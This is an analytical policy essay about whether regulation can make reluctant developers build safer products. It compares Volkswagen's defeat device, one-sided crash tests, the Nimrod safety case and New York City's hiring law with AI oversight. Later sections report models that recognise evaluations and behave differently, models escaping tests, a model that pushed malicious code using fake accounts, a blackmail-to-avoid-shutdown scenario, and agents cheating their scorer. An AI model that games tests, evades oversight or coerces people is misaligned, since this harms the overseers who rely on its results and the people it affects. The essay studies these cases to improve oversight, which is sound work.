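Airbags are the most useful of these cases because two of the conditions held and one was weak. Officials had a crash test and General Motors had a working device, but the regulator could back down, and the industry kept pressing until it did. Over the same years, the same carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their cars. A firm's wishes seem to matter most when it has reason to think the deadline will be postponed.

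Outsiders with money at stake also helped. Companies that hoped to sell catalysts gave the EPA evidence independent of the carmakers, and an insurer challenged the cancellation of the 1977 airbag rule in court and won. Without such outsiders, a regulator facing a united industry would have had to rely much more on what the industry told it.

These laws took years to work. Carmakers didn't meet targets set in 1970 until 1981, and the FDA needed 22 years to review the old drugs. Because these cases are well-known successes, we can't use them to estimate how often a law fails even when the conditions look good.

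### Misuse safeguards and model weights

Safeguards against misuse come fairly close to the car-exhaust case. Working versions already exist, such as the filters that Anthropic switched on in May 2025. To test them, a regulator could pay skilled people to spend a fixed number of hours trying to get weapons instructions out of a model, and count how often they succeed. This count would be less reliable than an exhaust reading, because a clever attacker may succeed where the testers failed. A rule for new models would also do nothing about old ones, just as a limit on new cars does nothing about old cars. Anyone who has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them and strip out the safeguards.

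A regulator could test the security of model weights in a similar way, by hiring a team to try to steal them. Even an indifferent developer wants some protection because the weights are very valuable to its competitors, but it may want less than the public needs. Ways to stop ordinary criminals and company insiders are largely known, but ways to stop the most capable states are not. According to RAND, developers would need the government's help with those, much as carmakers needed it to get the lead out of petrol.

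Leverage is the weaker condition for both. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but no official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve one before release. If approval were required, a threat to refuse it might be more believable than the EPA's was, because an AI company can keep selling its existing model while it fixes the next one, as OpenAI did after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A carmaker that failed certification in 1975 could not have kept selling its 1974 design as new.

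### Alignment

Alignment means getting a system to reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Parts of it can be measured. For example, OpenAI counted how often its models went after tempting targets in hacking tests, and a regulator could set a limit on that kind of failure.

A good test score would prove less about an AI model than about a car. A car in 1975 behaved the same on the test bench as on the road in the same conditions, although some carmakers later programmed their cars to behave differently when tested. A capable model may detect a test and change its behavior without its developer programming it to. A good result for today's model is also little evidence about a far more capable one, which will have options that today's model lacks. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether such a system is aligned, so a regulator would have no equivalent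 of grams per mile to write into the rule.

Technology forcing, as the National Research Council defines it, requires someone to have shown that the technology is feasible, at least as an experiment. Nobody can yet have shown that safety is feasible for AI systems much more capable than any that exist. When Muskie demanded car emissions cuts that seemed impossible, engineers could already see roughly what a solution would look like, because Houdry had built an early catalytic converter. There is no equivalent for these AI systems.

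Control over sales may also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the stronger of the two had reached any customer. A law that applies only at release would not cover such tests, leaving the same gap that the thalidomide licensee used.

A regulator could still copy the drug law and make the developer prove that its system is aligned. If nobody can supply that proof, the law amounts to a ban on the systems it covers. Some people would welcome a ban, but it is a different policy from making a reluctant developer build a safer product. If the regulator instead accepts whatever tests are available, a reluctant developer has a strong incentive to raise its scores, whether or not its system is aligned.

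### Can a law create the science it needs?

People who favour binding AI standards reasonably reply that drug and aviation regulators demanded evidence before there was a mature science of safety, and that this demand helped to produce the science.

Evidence supports the idea that regulation drives companies to do research. The FDA says that many companies set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time because of the 1962 law. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA's hearings on whether to delay the exhaust limits produced technical knowledge for the agency and the companies it regulated. Lee and colleagues counted American patents from 1968 to 1998 and found that patenting in both emission control and car safety rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when the rules were tightening, and fell in the 1980s, when they mostly weren't. Patents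 are a crude measure of useful invention, but we would expect this pattern if regulation drove research.

However, the drug law made companies pay for a method that scientists already trusted, the controlled trial. British researchers had published a famous one, on streptomycin for tuberculosis, in 1948. An AI law could likewise make developers pay for any good test of alignment that researchers come up with, and it could require them to fund the search for one. It is much less certain that the search would succeed in time.

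Aviation is a better example of a science that developed alongside its rules, because engineers learned new things from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it failed from metal fatigue. They could do this because the failure was obvious, they had wreckage to study, and they could repeat the conditions that caused it. Many alignment failures are like that, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and we would probably learn a lot if the law made developers report and investigate them. But if a model behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage, investigators would have much less to study beforehand.

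## How do firms satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose?

A firm can satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose when officials check only part of what they care about, or leave the firm to do the checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned their exhaust only during the test. Several carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that a crash test hit. The people who wrote the safety case for a British military aircraft assumed that the aircraft was safe. A New York City law on hiring software left employers to decide whether it covered them, and few published the audit it requires. Only Volkswagen's conduct was plainly fraud. A regulator can punish fraud, but can usually stop lawful evasion only by changing the rule.

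### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worst cars emitted about 2.8 grams, close to the 3.1 grams that federal rules allowed a new car in 1975. About 482,000 diesel cars in the United States were under suspicion at first, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

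The software could recognise the test because the test never varied. A technician puts the car on rollers and drives it through a published sequence of speeds, while the steering wheel barely moves. The EPA's notice of violation listed steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running among the signals the software used. Regulators had a good reason to use the same procedure for every car, since carmakers could fairly complain if their cars faced different tests. But this also let a dishonest carmaker program its cars for conditions it knew in advance.

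Outsiders found the gap by measuring cars' emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation in 2014. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within it. The two Volkswagens used different systems to remove these gases, so a single faulty part was an unlikely explanation.

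Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested them again and found little improvement. The company confessed only after federal and Californian officials made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the formal accusations in September 2015. The power to withhold a certificate, which had helped to force carmakers to adopt catalytic converters, also helped to expose Volkswagen's cheating.

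In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. By then the case covered about 590,000 cars, including some with larger engines, so the penalties came to about $7,300 per car. In a separate settlement in 2016, the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying cars back, compensating owners and reducing pollution. American courts also sent two employees to prison.

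Penalties on this scale would have deterred almost any company that expected to pay them. Volkswagen admitted that its staff had concluded they couldn't design a diesel that both met the American limit and attracted enough buyers. They presumably thought they were unlikely to get caught, and the cheating went undetected for about six years.

Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognise. Within days of making its accusation, the EPA told carmakers it would also test cars under other realistic driving conditions, which officials said they wouldn't disclose. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Like carmakers before these changes, xAI knew in advance which test would decide whether Grok 4.1 Thinking met the company's limit on lying.

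### A crash test that hit one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Its ratings have no legal force, but carmakers want good ones for their advertising. In 2012 it introduced a test that sends a car at 40 miles an hour into a barrier covering a quarter of its front, as if the driver had clipped a tree. The car always hit the barrier on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

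In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. "Intrusion" in the table is how far the structure pushed into the space around the occupant.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Intrusion compared with the driver's side | Did the two sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Slightly more | Yes |
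| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Almost identical | Yes |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Slightly more | Yes |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Substantially more | Yes |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Substantially more | Yes |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | 10 inches more | No |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | 13 inches more | No |

The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door tore off. IIHS engineers thought that Mazda and Subaru had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that was not visible. Some other differences between the two sides had innocent causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and the Encore lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

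An older IIHS test gives better evidence that carmakers were responding to the barrier's position. In this test the barrier overlaps 40 per cent of the car's front. Other countries run similar tests on right-hand-drive cars, so a model sold worldwide may be tested on either side. When the institute ran this test on the passenger's side of the RAV4, the car performed well. Toyota had protected both front seats in the kind of crash that was tested on both sides, but not in the kind that only the IIHS tested, and only on the left.

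No carmaker broke a rule, and the IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Every car has a driver but many trips have no passenger, so a carmaker committed to safety might also have started with the driver's side. But it would have planned to strengthen the passenger's side later, because front-seat passengers also die in frontal crashes, more than 1,600 of them in the United States in 2014. As long as the barrier struck only the driver's side, a carmaker with no such plan could earn the same rating as one that had it.

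In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* covers the first 13 vehicles rated. All had the top rating on the driver's side, but on the passenger's side one was only acceptable and two were marginal. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none had a poor or marginal structure and that the main remaining problem was protecting the passenger's head. These were midsize cars, so we can't compare them directly with the SUVs.

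For 2018, the IIHS made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its highest award. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating that April. In 2016, one of seven did. The two groups weren't necessarily the same models, and carmakers might have strengthened some of them anyway at the next redesign, but the improvement came soon after the institute started testing the passenger side.

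The IIHS could also have chosen which side to test at random. *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, by Mays, reports that it already did this when testing roof strength, which made carmakers reinforce both sides. Random selection needs no extra crashes, and a carmaker that leaves one side weak has an even chance of a bad result. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly had safeguards on its customer products but not on the internal test from which its models escaped.

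### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Since 2002, British regulations had required a safety case for each type of military aircraft, and the Nimrod had one. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented it.

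BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed the aircraft and introduced the flaws, wrote most of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod finished it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

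BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the unfinished work passed two further checks. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

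Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because for much of that time the Nimrod had flown without the combination of features that destroyed it. The original hot pipe dated from about 1969, but British Aerospace added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The air force also began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning.

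The regulations required an argument that the aircraft was safe and let the organisations responsible for the aircraft write it. People who are sure of a conclusion before they start tend to collect support for it. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and said they had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He also quoted a witness at an earlier rail inquiry who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois's auditors could easily fall into the same habit, since their job is to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

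Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted the regulator and the armed forces to write them, with a major role for the crews who flew and maintained the aircraft. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Crews have the knowledge to find faults in the document, and they have a motive because they may die if it is wrong. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent to these crews, because the people who understand a model best work for the company, while a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders.

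The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). In April 2010 it set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which carries out its own audits. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found most of the changes it examined in place, though the authority had never been fully staffed. The panel checked whether officials had adopted the recommendations, so its findings don't measure how much safer the aircraft became. OpenAI, like BAE, was judging its own product when it argued in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards.

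### New York City and self-declared scope

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) shortly before enforcement began that July.

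The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies might use the same software to score job applications. One might interview whoever scores highest. The other might say it needs no audit because its recruiters give the score and previous experience equal weight. An applicant can't see how the recruiters really decide, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the company's claim.

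For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for evidence of compliance in late 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have put the audit where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

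Employers had another reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. The law sets no limit on bias, but a published audit could help somebody sue under other discrimination laws. Audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often different groups succeed. If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market did worse. Some said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

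The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. The city was also unlikely to impose the penalty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible ones. 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

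The department agreed to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help show whether a company uses its software as it claims. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, but it is unclear how much effort the department will put into the hiring law.

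Better enforcement alone would not change the law's definition of a covered tool. *Null Compliance* suggests covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the score. The city could then determine whether the law applies by examining the software. xAI used the same kind of discretion as employers do under the current definition when it decided that its own limit on lying did not cover a coding model.

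### Fraud, carelessness and minimal compliance

American law had banned devices like Volkswagen's long before the company installed them, so regulators mainly needed a better way to catch a company that lied. The carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side, however, had never claimed that the passenger's side was equally strong, and the institute could get them to strengthen it too by moving the test barrier to that side.

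The Nimrod case falls between fraud and ritualism. BAE misled its customer, and Haddon-Cave questioned the company's ethical culture, but he also described widespread incompetence and complacency. The ministry had nothing to gain from an unsafe aircraft, and its team's conduct was closer to ritualism than to fraud. Larger fines might have made BAE more candid, but they would probably have had less effect on people who sincerely believed the aircraft was safe.

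In New York City, an employer that gives its hiring software little weight can legally publish nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that publishes nothing because it lies about that weight. If every employer using such software had to file a signed description of how it uses the score, the dishonest employer would at least have to lie to the city, and investigators could then compare the description with the company's records.

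### Were these rules better than none?

The one-sided crash test clearly led reluctant carmakers to sell safer cars than they had before. They made most of the vehicles they changed safer for drivers, who are in the car more often than anyone else. A carmaker committed to safety might have done more for passengers.

The American limit on nitrogen oxides did much less to reduce emissions from Volkswagen's diesels while the company was cheating. Other carmakers still had to meet the limit, however, and it eventually gave the government grounds to punish Volkswagen. The effect of New York City's law is harder to judge. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, but the researchers could not establish whether discrimination had fallen.

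The Nimrod's safety case may have been worse than having none. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The aircraft would have had the same flaws without the document, so it added danger only if someone would otherwise have kept looking for them. After the duct ruptured in November 2004, an engineer with no safety case to rely on might have asked what else could catch fire.

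## Can a regulator tell real AI safety work from a display of it?

A regulator can often test whether a developer has fixed a known fault in a model. It has much more trouble telling whether the model will behave as well outside the test, or whether the developer looked hard for faults that nobody has described yet. Published safety scores are a poor substitute for a regulator's own tests, because many improve whenever a developer builds a more capable model, even without any safety work.

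### Safety scores that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, track general capability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

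| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
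| Human jailbreaks | Resists users' tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first four safety benchmarks in the table correlate more closely with capability than the benchmarks of general ability correlate with one another, which is 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Most tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks measured something separate. Scores on sycophancy and weapons knowledge got worse as models improved. In 2024 a developer could therefore have advertised progress on ethics and truthfulness just by training a bigger model, while that model became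 more sycophantic and more useful to someone seeking to build a weapon. The sycophancy benchmark existed well before April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o without testing for sycophancy.

Small choices about scoring can decide whether a benchmark is any use. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure, while another is right 95 per cent of the time and always says it is certain. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first model scores

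0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24,

and the second scores 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. The overconfident model wins because it knows more. If we instead compare stated confidence directly with accuracy, the first model has no error and the second is 5 points out. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while the direct comparison had one of only 20.1 per cent.

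The capability-linked benchmarks still have some value despite these results. If a bigger model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off, and a regulator that only wants fewer falsehoods doesn't need to know why the model improved. The correlation with capability matters when a company offers the score as evidence of safety work, or when the same growth in capability makes the model more dangerous in other ways. Some defenders of alignment research argue that alignment is a separate problem from capability, because a model's goals may fail in unfamiliar situations while its abilities keep working. Ren and colleagues reply that current alignment benchmarks don't capture those failures. That seems to be a good argument against the benchmarks but a weaker one against alignment research.

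An obvious remedy is to test the same model before and after safety training, so that a difference in capability between models can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues doubt that voluntary norms of this kind last. They note that Google DeepMind reported a bias score from questions that their designers meant only as a comparison for the real test. They also think companies are especially likely to safety-wash under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, so a badly chosen reporting duty could make the problem worse. In the late 2010s, critics similarly accused technology companies of "ethics washing" when their ethics boards and published principles seemed designed to avoid regulation.

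The correlations may have changed since 2024. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time, and capability probably explains less of the difference between frontier models, since they are all very capable.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of them. They could recover the true rate by dividing that 1 per cent by the share of tests the model didn't recognise, but they may not know that share, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything to show it. Unlike Volkswagen, the developer may have done nothing wrong and may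 itself believe the good result.

Models can often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews 2025 research in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, from experiments by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. But in open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing remarks about a test changed the answers little, if at all.

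Developers can use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43 per cent of its automated audits, reviewers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need that information to know how much to discount the results. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 43 per cent figure, because a developer that never looked for such awareness would have had no unfavourable result to report.

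More realistic tests help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of this general kind found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. But realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

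#### Failures that a developer could explain away

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make it behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) explains that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

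*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust a developer's claim that such a model meant no harm because it thought nobody was real. When the researchers replayed the situation in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

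A passing result is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the developer and a specialist government tester can't agree on this, an ordinary regulator is unlikely to settle it. Results also depend on the choice of test. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra never went after the tempting targets the company had planted. But AISI found in September that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The tests may have measured different tendencies, but a regulator that saw only OpenAI's would have formed a much more favourable view of the model.

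Rare failures would be hard to rule out even if no model ever recognised a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* includes an evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. If a model passed each once, its true failure rate in similar situations could still be 3 per cent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A company whose agents perform millions of tasks a day would care about much lower rates.

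### Training for the test

A developer can also improve a score by training on cases like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which Anthropic's models sometimes used unethical means to achieve a goal they had been given. In the best-known scenario, the model blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant declining the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

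Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Another set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, looked much less like the test. Trained on these, the model did equally well on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on an audit.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on temptations similar to those in safety tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. It would have complied with a law that limited only the blackmail rate. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, so it can create the same false confidence as the Nimrod's safety case.

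The researchers at Anthropic tried this approach first because it was the obvious one. They discovered its weakness by running other audits, then looked for a better method. A developer that cared only about the legal limit could have stopped at 1 per cent and truthfully reported a large improvement.

Inspecting the training data might not expose that developer either. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice examples to fit the company's written principles more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The original and rewritten answers covered the same subject in a similar format, so an inspector comparing them would probably have had to repeat the training to learn how much the rewriting mattered.

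### Known failures and unknown ones

Several varied tests are harder to game than one, especially if some are secret. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing what they learned.

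The scoring blocked several shortcuts. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that a further benchmark existed. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They compared each model with its earlier version, which ruled out gains from using a bigger model and so avoided much of the safety-washing problem.

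For all ten failures, the best method improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against just one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which fits the experience with Claude. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures where the researchers had submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

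Cheaper safety work makes reluctant developers easier to regulate, because a smaller penalty is enough to compel it. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips used to train the target models. Work on a frontier model would cost far more, but an early trial was promising. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and raised its alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

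A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck, and occasionally they disguised a forbidden method so the reviewer wouldn't notice it. A regulator that let companies resubmit a model until it passed would invite the first kind of cheating.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark. Somebody then has to judge which research is worth doing, and experts find this difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent at first, little better than chance. It rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence.

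The final test was limited to 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Human agreement on these pairs was estimated at 77 per cent. The best AI model on this test, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

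If a regulator rejected a developer's research plan as inadequate, the developer could probably find a respected expert who disagreed. The regulator could still reject a plan that no expert would defend, but a reluctant developer can easily avoid submitting one. The regulator also can't safely hand the judgement to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no AI agent tried to sabotage the research. For example, ten studies by copies of one model may all contain the same mistake but look like ten independent confirmations.

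### Grading the main kinds of safety work

The grades below are judgements about how well a competent outsider with good access could verify each kind of work today.

| Kind of work | Grade | What an outsider can check | What is likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | High | Whether skilled attackers get past them in a fixed time | New methods of attack |
| Weight security | High against ordinary attackers, low against the most capable states | Whether a hired team can steal the weights | Attackers better than the hired team |
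| Dangerous-capability tests | Medium | Whether the developer's results hold up when someone else repeats the test | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out |
| Incident reports | Medium | Whether a report matches the company's records | Incidents that nobody noticed or recorded |
| Alignment training | Medium for known failures, low otherwise | Scores on varied, hidden tests | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations or when the model detects no test |
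| Search for unknown failures | Low | Time, staff, access and records | Whether the search was any good |

Misuse safeguards get the best grade because an attack either produces the forbidden answer or doesn't, and because resistance to jailbreaks doesn't come automatically with capability. But a regulator would have to keep updating its attacks. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that passed in January might have failed a month later. AISI also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was effective, but that further training by someone who had downloaded the model might undo the effect.

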